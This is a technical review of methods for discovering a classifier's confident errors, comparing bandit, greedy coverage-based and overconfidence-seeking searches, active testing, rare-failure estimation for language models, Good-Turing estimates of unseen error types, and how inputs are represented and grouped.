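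A searcher who uses the first query on the linked set has a 10% chance of finding all 100 errors. Otherwise, the searcher finds about 10.9 errors with the remaining 99 queries. This plan finds 19.8 errors on average, and greedy search finds 11, or 56% as many. If the pool holds 20 linked sets, a searcher who tries one input from each until one is an error finds about 83 errors on average, while greedy search still finds 11.

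Greedy search can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy. Golovin and Krause constructed "treasure hunting" problems, in which some items have little value themselves but together encode the location of a large reward. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can come close to the best policy on all such problems, even if the utility is just a sum of fixed rewards. These problems are extreme, and a classifier's errors are unlikely to be arranged this way. But they show that greedy search has no general guarantee here, so any good result on real data depends on the properties of that data.

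Adaptive submodularity also makes greedy search faster, an advantage this search partly loses. Bansal and Weld put the running time of their search at the order of $B^2N^2$ for $B$ queries and $N$ inputs, against $N \log N$ for least-confident-first. If expected gains never rise, a program can save much of this work by treating each input's last known gain as a ceiling. It recalculates the gain of the input with the highest ceiling, and if that input still comes first, it can skip the others. This made greedy search between 3.5 and 7 times faster on Golovin and Krause's smaller set of sensors and 30 to 38 times faster on the larger one.

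When inputs in a group share an error rate, finding an error can raise the gains of the group's other inputs above their old upper bounds. The update formula changes the estimates of only one group at a time, so the program can recalculate that group's gains after each error and keep using the old bounds for all other groups.

### Greedy search against the bandit

Bansal and Weld compared Greedy-conf with UUB, least-confident-first and the omniscient greedy benchmark on their rebuilt versions of the four datasets. They capped each test set at 5,000 inputs. For the three text datasets they used logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and turns the total into a confidence. For the photographs they trained a small five-layer neural network.

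Crowd workers rated how black each animal was, from 1 (no black patches) to 5 (completely black), so that black cats could be left out of the training photographs. Only a rating of 5 counted as black. On a sample of 100 photographs, the workers' agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it. It is approximate, because the published figures are averages.

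| Dataset | Greedy-conf's gain over the bandit | Greedy-conf's share of the benchmark | Bandit's share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, subjective or objective | 24.08% | 63.12% | about 51% |
| Film sentences, positive or negative | 42.67% | 58.75% | about 41% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.89% | 73.54% | about 52% |
| Cats and dogs | 46.37% | 48.27% | about 33% |

The search reached an average of 60.9% of the benchmark's utility across the four shares in the table, and less than that on two of the datasets. The paper's abstract describes this result as "within 60.9%" of the benchmark, which would normally mean that the method fell short by at most 60.9% and so might have reached only 39.1%.

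The shortfall comes from not knowing the labels. It was largest for the photographs, which the search compared by raw pixels, and smallest for the Amazon reviews, the only dataset whose errors nobody had engineered. The Amazon result is encouraging for ordinary use, though it comes from one dataset.

### A contest scored by one side's rules

The comparison measured how much coverage-based utility each search collected, which Greedy-conf is designed to maximise and the bandit is not. Bansal and Weld acknowledge this and call the bandit's lower score unsurprising. The result shows that a search designed for coverage achieves more of it than a search designed for something else. That was worth checking, but it is far from showing that greedy search is the better method.

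Bansal and Weld kept the bandit's usual way of picking a group, but had UUB then take the input there with the highest expected coverage gain instead of a random one, because this version did best on their measure. Since both searches chose inputs within groups by the same principle, most of the remaining difference between them must come from how they chose the groups.

The bandit was also at a disadvantage compared with the original paper because it searched groups made by k-means instead of by Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, which had concentrated the errors better.

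More surprisingly, the bandit also lost to least-confident-first. Bansal and Weld explain that the bandit wasn't designed for a utility with diminishing returns. That can't be the whole explanation, because least-confident-first, which simply goes down a list, wasn't either. A more likely reason is that low confidence was a good sign of an error on these datasets, so going down the list found many errors. The success of the confidence prior also suggests this. Greedy-conf beat least-confident-first in these experiments, but least-confident-first won when Maurer and Bennette reran the comparison later in 2018.

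Lakkaraju and colleagues had found the opposite order on all four datasets when they scored the searches by errors found minus labelling costs. Their decision trees give the same confidence to every input that reaches the same final branch, so ranking by confidence can't separate those inputs. The two papers also used different groups and different versions of the data. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two papers which search finds more errors.

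Bansal and Weld report only utility, though a table of how many errors each search found would have helped. Maurer and Bennette don't compare the searches by utility, because each search relies on its own utility, and instead score all of them on a separate measure.

Another fair approach is to score every search on every utility. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, did this for active search, the closely related problem of finding rare, valuable items in a large collection when each label is expensive. In one of their tests, the items were chemical compounds that bind to any of 14 proteins, mixed with 100,000 others. With 500 queries, a search that counted every find equally discovered 428 of these compounds on average, while one that gave less credit for each further find on the same protein discovered 328.

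They also scored both searches on a third utility, which has its own diminishing returns and which neither search had tried to maximise. The second search scored 34.0 and the first 17.0. The second search made about a quarter fewer finds but spread them far more evenly across the proteins. With a table like this, users can see how many finds they would give up for variety and decide whether to do so, which they can't do from Bansal and Weld's results.

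### Looking further ahead

Nguyen and Garnett's main utility sums $\log(1 + m)$ over all types, where $m$ is the number of finds of each type. The first find of a type adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. In the ten-input example, the second error in A adds only 4% as much as the first under coverage, but 59% as much under the logarithm. The logarithm therefore gives some credit for a few confirming examples, while coverage gives very little.

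Switching to this utility doesn't restore a guarantee. Nguyen and Garnett proved that, for a broad family of utilities with diminishing returns, no policy with a reasonable running time can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's average utility. Their proof, like the treasure hunts, uses a large reward hidden behind a secret set of items.

They estimate the chance that an item is of a given type from its nearest neighbours:

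$$p = \frac{\gamma + \text{labelled neighbours of that type}}{1 + \text{labelled neighbours}}$$

This is Bansal and Weld's update with $\lambda = 1$ and the prior $\gamma$, except that each item has its own set of neighbours instead of belonging to a fixed group. The estimate for an item at the edge of a group can then use labels from both sides of the border.

The method chooses each query by estimating its effect on the rest of the search. For each candidate and each possible answer, it estimates the result of using all the remaining queries at once on the most promising batch of items. It then picks the candidate with the best average result. This is an approximation, because a real searcher would keep reacting to answers, but an exact calculation would have to follow every sequence of answers, which is impractical for more than a few queries. With this approximation, the method still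 favours informative queries early on, when there are enough queries left to use the information, and switches to queries likely to find errors towards the end.

Nguyen and Garnett compared this lookahead search with a one-step greedy search like Bansal and Weld's, using the logarithmic utility. Looking ahead raised the score by 1% for finding machine learning papers of nine types, 23% for compounds that bind to nine proteins, and 60% for molecules with useful reactions to light. In the protein test, the lookahead search collected less than the one-step search at first and overtook it later, as one would expect if it was giving up early finds to gain information.

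On the light-sensitive molecules, even a search that took turns among the types beat the one-step search, 11.7 to 8.7. With 29 types and only 100 queries, covering many types mattered more than usual.

This method would need some adapting to find a classifier's errors. In active search, the label gives the item's type, and the searcher knows the number of types in advance. An oracle's label of "dog" does not show whether the dog belongs to a known blind spot or a new one. The searcher would have to use groups of similar inputs as the types, and the result would depend on how good the groups were.

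### Bandits with diminishing returns

Other work keeps the bandit's bonus for uncertainty but replaces the fixed reward for each find with one that has diminishing returns. Yue and Guestrin's *Linear Submodular Bandits and their Application to Diversified Retrieval* does this for news recommendation, where a second article on the same event is worth less to a reader than the first, and the reader's interests are unknown at the start. The algorithm estimates how much interesting new material each article would add to those already on the list, adds a bonus for uncertainty about that estimate, and picks the article with the highest total.

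In a test, real readers saw ten articles a day for ten days, some chosen by this algorithm and some by a rival. The algorithm did better in 24 of 26 sessions against a method that covered topics but never explored, and in 21 of 27 against one that explored but learned separately for each place in the list. In both comparisons, readers gave its articles an average of a little over half an "interested" mark more per day than the rival's.

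*Adaptive Submodular Maximization in Bandit Setting*, by Gabillon, Kveton and colleagues, is the closest match to the search for confident errors. Their system asks each new user whether they like certain film genres, and a "yes" covers the films in that genre. Science fiction would cover 23% of the films, but only 12% of users favour it, so its expected coverage is 2.8%. Crime would cover only 13%, but 32% of users favour it, so it is the better first question, with an expected coverage of 4.1%. The same calculation put group A ahead of group C.

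The system has to learn the percentages of users from experience. It adds the bandit's bonus to each estimated chance before multiplying by the coverage:

$$\left(\hat{p}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}\right) \times \text{coverage that a "yes" would add}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of users so far who said yes to genre $i$, $n_i$ is the number asked about it, and $t$ counts the users. Because the bonus is multiplied by the coverage, the system explores most where a success would be worth most. Its total shortfall relative to a greedy search that knows the true percentages grows only logarithmically with the number of users.

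This result relies on two conditions that a search for errors doesn't meet. The answers must be independent, so that liking crime films has no bearing on liking horror. The system must also start afresh with each user, so it can ask the same question thousands of times, whereas a searcher with one pool can query each photograph only once. A follow-up by Gabillon, Kveton and colleagues, *Large-Scale Optimistic Adaptive Submodularity*, relates the probability of each answer to the item's features, so that answers about some items help to predict others. This suits a search for blind spots better.

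Theorists have also studied the exact form of the coverage-based utility, which is called a "sum-max" function. It takes the highest value in each row of a table among the chosen columns, then adds these values. In Bansal and Weld's utility, the rows are the inputs in the pool and the columns are the possible queries. *Sum-max Submodular Bandits* (Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that picks $M$ of $K$ columns in each of $T$ rounds and receives only the total reward as feedback. Its shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{MKT}$, measured against the share of the best fixed choice's reward that the greedy method guarantees, which is 65% when $M = 10$.

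That is fast for such problems. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (Tajdini, Jain and Jamieson, 2023) shows that for submodular utilities in general, with noisy rewards, the shortfall must grow at a rate of about $T^{2/3}$ unless there are enough rounds to try whole sets one by one.

Even the faster rate hardly helps someone with a single pool. With 1,000 possible queries, ten choices a round and rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall per round after $T$ rounds is about $100/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about a million rounds. The learner in that problem starts knowing nothing about the table, whereas someone searching for confident errors can calculate every similarity in advance and lacks only the labels.

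Some of this work could still help limit labelling effort. *Submodular Bandit Problem Under Multiple Constraints* (2020) handles limits on both the number of items and their total cost. A searcher could use such limits to cap how many reviews people read and how many hours they spend reading. Bansal and Weld's greedy search counts a one-line review and a three-page one as the same amount of work.

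## Expected errors, overconfidence and how many errors remain

The bandit search and the coverage-based search both treat every confident error as worth finding, but Maurer and Bennette disagree. A calibrated classifier is wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, so a searcher who checks 100 of them and finds 10 errors has learned only that the stated confidence was accurate.

They argue that a search should look for overconfidence, meaning more errors than the classifier's confidence implies. Users can plan for a known error rate, for example by having someone check every answer with confidence below 0.95, but they plan badly when the confidence is misleading. Recalibration, which adjusts the stated confidence to match the classifier's real accuracy, may also correct overconfidence.

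This objection works well for errors scattered at random, but less well for errors that cluster. Maurer and Bennette define overconfidence as the gap between a stated confidence and the accuracy over all inputs with that confidence. In the earlier example of daylight and night photographs, this gap is zero, so recalibration would change nothing. But all 20 errors were on night photographs, so finding them would still help anyone who takes pictures at night, even though their number was expected.

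### Higher rewards for more confident errors

Maurer and Bennette's "facility locations" utility is

$$W(Q) = \sum_{q \in S} \log\frac{1}{1-c_{M,q}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in D_{test}} \min_{q \in S} d(x,q),$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs in the pool. The first part rewards each discovered error according to the classifier's confidence in that error, whereas the coverage-based utility uses the confidence of its neighbours. The second part subtracts the average distance from the pool's inputs to the nearest discovered error, which encourages the search to spread out. The name comes from research on where to build warehouses and similar facilities, which weighs the value of each site against its distance from customers.

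If the stated confidence $c$ is accurate, a searcher must check on average $1/(1-c)$ answers to find one error. The reward is the logarithm of that number. Maurer and Bennette use the logarithm so that the search doesn't spend a small budget looking for extremely rare errors.

| Confidence | Answers checked per error, if calibrated | Reward for an error | Average reward per query, if calibrated |
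|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

The last column shows that even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the average reward is highest for the least confident answers in the pool. This is a weakness of the utility, because it still rewards a searcher for collecting expected errors. Answers at 0.99 confidence would have to be wrong 8% of the time, eight times the rate their confidence implies, to give the same average reward per query as calibrated answers at 0.65.

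Without the logarithm, every calibrated answer would have an average reward of 1, and only overconfidence could raise it. But one error at 0.99 confidence would then be worth as much as 35 errors at 0.65, so a search could use up its budget looking for a few unlikely errors.

The balance between reward and distance also depends on the units of the features. If all the features were ten times larger, the distance term would count ten times as much. Maurer and Bennette suggest that users could rescale the two terms to suit their priorities, but give no rule for this.

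### Estimating the chance of an error

Like Bansal and Weld's search, this one greedily picks the query with the highest expected gain. The expected gain simplifies to the estimated chance of an error multiplied by what an error there would add:

$$\hat\phi(q) \times \left[\log\frac{1}{1-c_{M,q}} + \text{reduction in average distance}\right]$$

Suppose an input with a confidence of 0.70 lies far from all known errors, so an error there would reduce the average distance by 0.30, for a total gain of 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.50. A second input, with a confidence of 0.95, lies close to a known error, so an error there would reduce the distance by only 0.02, for a total gain of 3.00 + 0.02 = 3.02. If the estimated chances of an error are 40% and 25%, the expected gains are 0.60 and 0.76, and the search queries the second input. Its estimated chance of an error is five times the 5% that its confidence implies.

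Bansal and Weld estimated these chances separately for each group of similar inputs. Maurer and Bennette instead fit a single logistic regression to all the answers so far:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 c_{M,x} + \sum_j \beta_j x_j)}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and the program recalculates the weights $\beta$ after each query. If the first few errors are on dark photographs, the weight for darkness rises, and so does the estimated chance of an error for every dark photograph in the pool. The program needs at least one error and one correct answer to fit the weights, so until then it uses one minus the confidence as the estimated chance of an error.

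A single weight per feature can't represent every pattern. If the classifier fails on very dark and very bright photographs but not on those in between, one weight for brightness can't represent this, but separate groups could. The weights are also unreliable after only a few answers. Maurer and Bennette acknowledge that the search learns slowly on small budgets, and they add in their conference poster that the learning can be inconsistent.

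### Errors found and errors expected

To compare searches that have different utilities, Maurer and Bennette use the standardized discovery ratio. This is the number of errors found divided by the number that the confidence of the queried answers predicts:

$$\frac{|S|}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_{M,q})}$$

If a search makes 100 queries with an average confidence of 0.9, it should find 10 errors. If it finds 16, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 1.6. Medical statisticians use a similar ratio to compare the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from the patients' initial risks. With 100 queries, a ratio of 1.6 is only moderate evidence of overconfidence, because 16 or more errors would turn up about 4% of the time if each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong.

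The ratio can reveal blind spots that don't show up in average calibration. A search that queried only the 50 night photographs would find 20 errors where the classifier's confidence predicts 10, a ratio of 2, even though the classifier is calibrated overall.

But the ratio doesn't measure how many unexpected errors there are. Suppose one search makes 100 queries at a confidence of 0.70 and finds 45 errors when 30 were expected, while another makes 100 queries at 0.95 and finds 10 when 5 were expected. The second search has the higher ratio, 2 against 1.5, but it found only 5 more errors than expected, while the first found 15 more.

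### A conflicting result on the same datasets

Bansal and Weld found that their greedy search achieved higher coverage-based utility than least-confident-first on all four of their datasets. When Maurer and Bennette reran the comparison on the same datasets, least-confident-first did better on all four.

| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | up to 5,000 per dataset | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs per dataset |
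| Queries | 50 in the plot comparing the two priors | 100 |
| Classifier for texts | logistic regression | logistic regression |
| Classifier for photographs | five-layer network | ten-layer network |
| Errors that count | wrong answers above the threshold | all wrong answers, in the printed formula |

Luck is unlikely to explain the reversal, given the 1,000 repetitions. The different image network can't explain it on the three text datasets, because both groups used logistic regression there.

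The query budget's size may matter more. Maurer and Bennette used a number of queries equal to 10% of each sample's size, whereas 50 queries from 5,000 inputs is 1%. As a search finds more errors, their spread affects its coverage less.

The two groups may also have used different values of $\sigma$, which neither reports. A small $\sigma$ favours searches that find many errors. Maurer and Bennette also don't say whether the coverage-based search in their rerun began with the more successful confidence prior. Their printed formula for the search's expected gain leaves out the sum over the pool. This may just be shorthand, but a program that followed the formula literally would ignore coverage. Both groups released their code and data, so other researchers could test these explanations by changing one setting at a time.

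Least-confident-first succeeded even though overconfidence wasn't always worst among the least confident answers. According to Maurer and Bennette's poster, overconfidence was strongest at confidence levels between 0.65 and 0.80 for the two sets of film sentences, but between 0.85 and 1 for the Amazon reviews and between 0.75 and 0.95 for the photographs. Less confident answers can still contain more errors. For example, if 33% of answers at 0.67 confidence are wrong and 20% of those at 0.95 are wrong, only the second group is overconfident, but a searcher will find more errors in the first.

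### How well the new search performed

Maurer and Bennette criticized the coverage-based search because a simple baseline beat it on its own utility. This criticism partly applies to their search too. In the conference version of their paper, least-confident-first earned more facility-location utility than their search on both sets of film sentences, though an earlier version described the two as comparable on one set. They explain that overconfidence in these sets was greatest just above the threshold, where least-confident-first starts. Their search usually did better on the Amazon reviews and the photographs, but its results varied widely between samples.

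All four searches had similar discovery ratios on the film sentences. On the Amazon reviews, the new search was typically the most efficient. On the photographs of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage-based search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and least-confident-first searches.

These figures imply that the coverage-based search's ratio on the photographs was about a third higher than the bandit's. This is fairer evidence for the coverage-based search than Bansal and Weld's own comparison, because neither search was designed to maximise the ratio. But Maurer and Bennette's new search was designed to find overconfidence, which the ratio measures, so its lead is less surprising. They don't report how many errors each search found.

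### Measuring the error rate with a random audit

Like the workers' finds in Beat the Machine, the results of these searches can't show how common errors are. If 30 of 100 queries find errors, the error rate in the whole pool might be 25% or 1%. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that labelling the inputs a model is least certain about will probably make the model look worse than it is. A search that misses a large blind spot can also make a classifier look better than it is.

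The simplest solution is to check a random sample of the confident answers. Suppose an auditor checks 300 and finds no errors. If 1% of the confident answers were wrong, the chance of finding none would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if an auditor finds no errors in $n$ random checks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$.

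An error rate limit of 1% still allows 10,000 errors in a million answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error. If the auditor finds 3 errors in 300 checks, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

A random audit can also test for overall overconfidence. If the 300 answers have an average confidence of 0.95, the auditor should expect 15 errors, and 30 would be strong evidence that the confidence is too high. As with coverage-based utility, the result applies to future inputs only if they resemble the pool. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) states the same condition.

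### Active testing

Active testing is meant to estimate the error rate accurately from fewer labels. It samples suspicious inputs more often, then gives each of them less weight to correct for this. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs in a pool look suspicious and include 300 errors, while the other 9,000 include 90. The true error rate is 3.9%. If an auditor takes half of the sample from each part, about 15.5% of the checked answers will be wrong. To correct this, the auditor counts each error from the suspicious part as 0.2 of an error and each error from the rest as 1.8, which brings the average back to 3.9%.

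Kossen and colleagues use a formula that also allows for the inputs already removed from the pool:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} v_t\,\ell_t, \qquad v_t = 1 + \frac{N-B}{N-t}\left(\frac{1}{(N-t+1)\,q_t} - 1\right)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the answer checked at step $t$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $q_t$ is the probability that the auditor would pick that input. With purely random sampling, every weight $v_t$ is 1. If the budget is much smaller than the pool, the weight is close to $1/(Nq_t)$.

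The correction works only if every remaining input has some chance of selection at each step. A greedy search always takes the input with the highest score, so reweighting can't correct its results. The original bandit search draws at random within each group, so it can give a rough error rate for each one. But it tends to stop sampling a group after a chance run of correct answers, which makes these estimates too low on average.

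Confident errors are the hardest case for active testing. If the auditor uses the classifier's own confidence to choose which items to check, confident errors have a very small chance of being selected. An error with a hundredth of the usual chance counts as 100 errors when it is selected, so most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

Kossen and colleagues therefore recommend using a separate model to predict where the classifier is wrong. On one set of clothing images, selecting images by a neural network's own uncertainty worked worse than random sampling. A random forest, a simpler model that needs less computation, did better than every other option on that set because its mistakes differed from the network's. In larger tests, they used groups of separately trained networks and needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two image datasets, and about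 half as many on a harder one. These networks learned from the original training data, which someone who buys a classifier doesn't have.

This form of active testing can lose its advantage when the second model is poor. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that random sampling beat it on both of their image datasets, probably because the second model predicted the classifier's errors badly. Their own method adds predicted labels for the whole pool from another powerful model. Suppose the classifier's error rate, measured against these labels, is 5% for the pool but 8% for the weighted sample. The sample probably contains too many errors, so the method lowers its estimate by up to three percentage points.

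This adjustment introduces no systematic error as long as the auditor fixes its strength in advance, even if the cheap labels are poor. Good cheap labels make the estimate more precise. With a correlation of 0.8 between the estimates from true and cheap labels, the best adjustment removes 64% of the variance. The method was more accurate than random sampling and older active testing in nearly all tests, which used up to 500 labels, and it gave reliable confidence intervals. The gain would be smaller for confident errors that the labelling model shares with the classifier, because the cheap labels would mark those answers as correct.

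### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so rare that even thousands of random checks may not find one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies such failures in language models whose developers had trained them further to avoid a particular mistake. In its main example, the model has to write a comparison of two secret codes that takes the same time whether or not they match, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. A test of 2,000 answers typically finds no failures, which puts the rate below about 0.15%. But if the test finds none both before and after the extra training, developers can't tell from it whether the training helped.

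Their method undoes some or all of the extra training's effect on the model's word probabilities, then pushes further in the same direction until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the trained model. Suppose 12% of answers fail 5.5 steps from the trained model, and the rate falls by a factor of 4.5 with each step back. The trained model's rate would then be about 3 in 100,000. The method uses the probabilities of the words in the failed answers to estimate how fast the rate falls, so it needs only one batch of labelled answers.

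With about 1,000 labels per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates that the researchers measured directly with far larger samples. The worst misses included one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. All the tests used fixed coding prompts and one model with 8 billion parameters. The method requires the model's word probabilities before and after the extra training, so someone who can only access a finished model through the internet couldn't use it.

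In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. Their method uses the model's internal activity to judge which partly written answers seem likely to end in failure, and allocates more samples to those. Both methods need the failure defined in advance, so they can measure a known kind of error but can't discover a new one.

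The size of a mistake matters as well as its frequency when researchers compare such methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditing effort. It proposes a family of scoring rules for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude.

### Kinds of error that nobody has seen

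An auditor may also want to know how likely the next error is to be of a new kind. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The usual method, Good–Turing estimation, uses the species seen exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 random confident answers and finds 60 errors. They fall into several types, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next answer will be an error of a new type is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the next answer is an error, the estimated chance that it will be of a new type is 5/60, or about 8%.

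Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this estimate to software that volunteers test before release. They prefer it to a count of the remaining defects because ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true value averaged 28%. The estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples, so a developer who treated it as a safe limit would often be wrong.

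Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that holds whatever the frequencies of the types. With 95% probability, the Good–Turing estimate from $N$ random draws is within

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{N}}$$

of the true value. For 300 draws this is 30 percentage points, too wide to be useful, and for 10,000 it is 5. Actual errors are often much smaller than this limit.

These estimates also require random draws. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, warns that the chance of finding each species must stay roughly constant. A test program that adapts to what it finds violates this condition, and so does a guided search for confident errors. The coverage-based search avoids repeating known errors, so it would tend to produce many types seen only once and make the estimate of the unseen share too high. A bandit that keeps returning to one group would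 probably make the estimate too low.

Finding the remaining error types can require observing many more failures. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) suggest that the number of known error types in language models grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. At the rate they use for planning, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures. They present this as an assumption, based on published lists of about 8 to 20 types drawn from roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures. The estimate depends heavily on the growth pattern. If the number of types instead grows roughly with the square root of the number of failures, an alternative they also mention, going from 10 types to 15 takes only 2.25 times as many failures.

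These figures all depend on what counts as a type. If an auditor treats white dogs as one type, 40 misclassified white dogs add nothing to the number of types seen once. If the auditor sorts the same photographs by breed, several breeds may appear only once, which raises the estimated share of unseen errors. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good–Turing estimation to judge whether a model has enough data for the situations in which it will be used, calls the choice of categories a key step. Finer categories describe those situations better but leave fewer examples in each.

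## How inputs are compared and grouped

A search for errors, like the estimate of unseen error types, depends on how the searcher sorts the inputs, which has to be decided before the first query. The bandit search needs groups of similar inputs, and the greedy search needs both groups and the distances between inputs. For either search, a program first turns each text or photograph into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then compares the lists.

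### Word counts, pixels and learned features

Lakkaraju et al. and Bansal and Weld both represented each text by its words, ignoring their order. Two reviews are close if they share most of their words, which helps when a classifier makes errors on texts with particular vocabulary. But the opposite phrases "not good, just bad" and "not bad, just good" have the same representation, and the similar phrases "dull and lifeless" and "a tedious mess" have no words in common.

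Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their raw pixels, so two images are close if they are light and dark in the same places. Suppose a photograph of 10,000 pixels shows a white dog (brightness 0.9) on a dark sofa (brightness 0.2). A photograph of a white cat in the same spot differs from it at only 500 pixels, around the outline. A photograph of the same dog at the other end of the sofa differs at 4,000 pixels, the 2,000 that the dog has left and the 2,000 that it now fills. The distances are

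$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.7^2} = 15.7 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{4{,}000 \times 0.7^2} = 44.3.$$

The first photograph of the dog is therefore almost three times as far from the second photograph of the same dog as from the photograph of the cat. If the classifier labels all three "cat", it is right about the cat and makes the same error on both photographs of the dog. With $\sigma$ at 20, the first dog photograph has a similarity of 0.46 to the cat photograph and 0.11 to the second dog photograph, so the coverage-based utility would give the searcher about four times as much credit for "explaining" the correct answer as for explaining the repeated error.

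The searcher can't detect this from the mathematics, because the utility is submodular even if the similarities are random numbers. Bansal and Weld also used the same kind of distance to guide their searches and to score them, so a search could score well by covering different patterns of light and dark. The first five errors their greedy search found do look more varied than the bandit's, which suggests that the pixels captured something useful, but five photographs are weak evidence.

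Raw pixels and word counts also produce very long lists of numbers, which make distances slow to compute. Maurer and Bennette shortened them with singular value decomposition, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most across the data. In photographs, these combinations may well describe the lighting and background instead of the animal.

Another option is an embedding, the list of numbers that an inner layer of a trained neural network computes for an input. A network that has learned to recognise many kinds of object tends to compute similar numbers for two photographs of a dog, wherever the dog is sitting. In *DOMINO*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of embedding affects how well a program recovers known groups of errors. They counted how many of the ten most typical members of each recovered group belonged to the true group. With simulated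 errors on ordinary photographs, the share was 57% for CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, about 48% for BiT, a network trained on images alone, and about 34% for a network with random settings.

With real trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own inner features by nearly 15 percentage points, probably because a classifier that has learned to rely on colour encodes little about the shape of a nose. The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own features was much smaller when the errors came from a misleading clue, which the classifier must encode to rely on it. A specialised embedding can still beat a general-purpose one. On chest X-rays with simulated errors, a network trained on X-rays and their reports scored 77%, against 70% for BiT.

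### Adding the classifier's confidence

Confidence can separate inputs that look alike to the searcher but that the classifier treats differently. Suppose a group of 40 light-coloured animals, all labelled "cat", includes 14 dogs. The classifier labelled half of them with a confidence near 0.95, and only 2 of those are dogs. It labelled the other half with a confidence near 0.75, because long noses counted slightly against "cat", and 12 of those are dogs. The whole group has an error rate of 35%, but splitting it by confidence gives one group with a rate of 10% and another with a rate of 60%, a difference that a bandit search can use.

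Grouping by confidence alone would put white dogs with any other animal that got 0.75. This helps explain why Lakkaraju and colleagues' groups, based on both features and confidence, concentrated the errors best. To check that this was not just an effect of group size, they moved inputs between groups at random, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. Their original groups had 32–37% lower entropy than the random ones on all four datasets.

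### Querying where a second model disagrees

An embedding can also provide a check on the classifier's predictions. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, tried this on the photographs of cats and dogs, with black cats missing from the classifier's training data and "dog" as the critical class. They computed an embedding for each of 5,000 test photographs with ResNet50, a network already trained on a large image collection, and used k-means to divide the photographs into two clusters, one for each class. Photographs that the classifier labeled "dog" but that fell in the cat cluster became candidates for a query.

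The search first queries the candidates whose cluster is least clear. It then retrains ResNet50 on the answers, uses it to label the remaining photographs, and takes the new disagreements with the classifier as the next candidates. It orders these by combining ResNet50's uncertainty, its record on similar training examples and the labels of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. ResNet50 improves during this process, while the classifier under examination stays the same.

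With perfect labels, this search found more errors than the bandit search, the coverage-based search and the simpler baselines. The coverage-based search did about as well as least-confident-first and better than the bandit. Dong and colleagues counted errors found, which the bandit is meant to maximize and which neither Bansal and Weld nor Maurer and Bennette reported. Their result is therefore useful evidence, though from only one dataset, that the coverage-based search can beat the bandit on that measure.

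They also simulated an oracle that makes mistakes. When 30% of its labels were wrong, their search identified about 320 errors and the coverage-based search fewer than 200. Wrong labels can also make correct answers look like errors, so the error count is less informative. If the classifier is wrong on half of 100 queried photographs, this oracle will on average report 35 of those errors and mislabel 15 correct answers as errors.

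Asking several people about each photograph did not solve the problem. A majority vote of three people who are each wrong 30% of the time is still wrong 22% of the time, and it uses three labels. In the experiment where several people labeled each photograph, all the searches found fewer errors because they could check only a third as many photographs. With fewer than 100 queries, Dong and colleagues' search did worse than the others because its second network had too few correct examples to learn from.

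The method depends on having a second model that is right where the classifier is wrong. Such a model was easy to get for cats and dogs, which are common in large image collections, but a user who has one might do better to replace the classifier with it. If both models make the same mistake, the photograph never becomes a candidate. The most confident errors were the hardest to find. Dong and colleagues describe their method as better at high thresholds, but its reported accuracy was 81% at a threshold of 0.65, 85% at 0.75, 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95.

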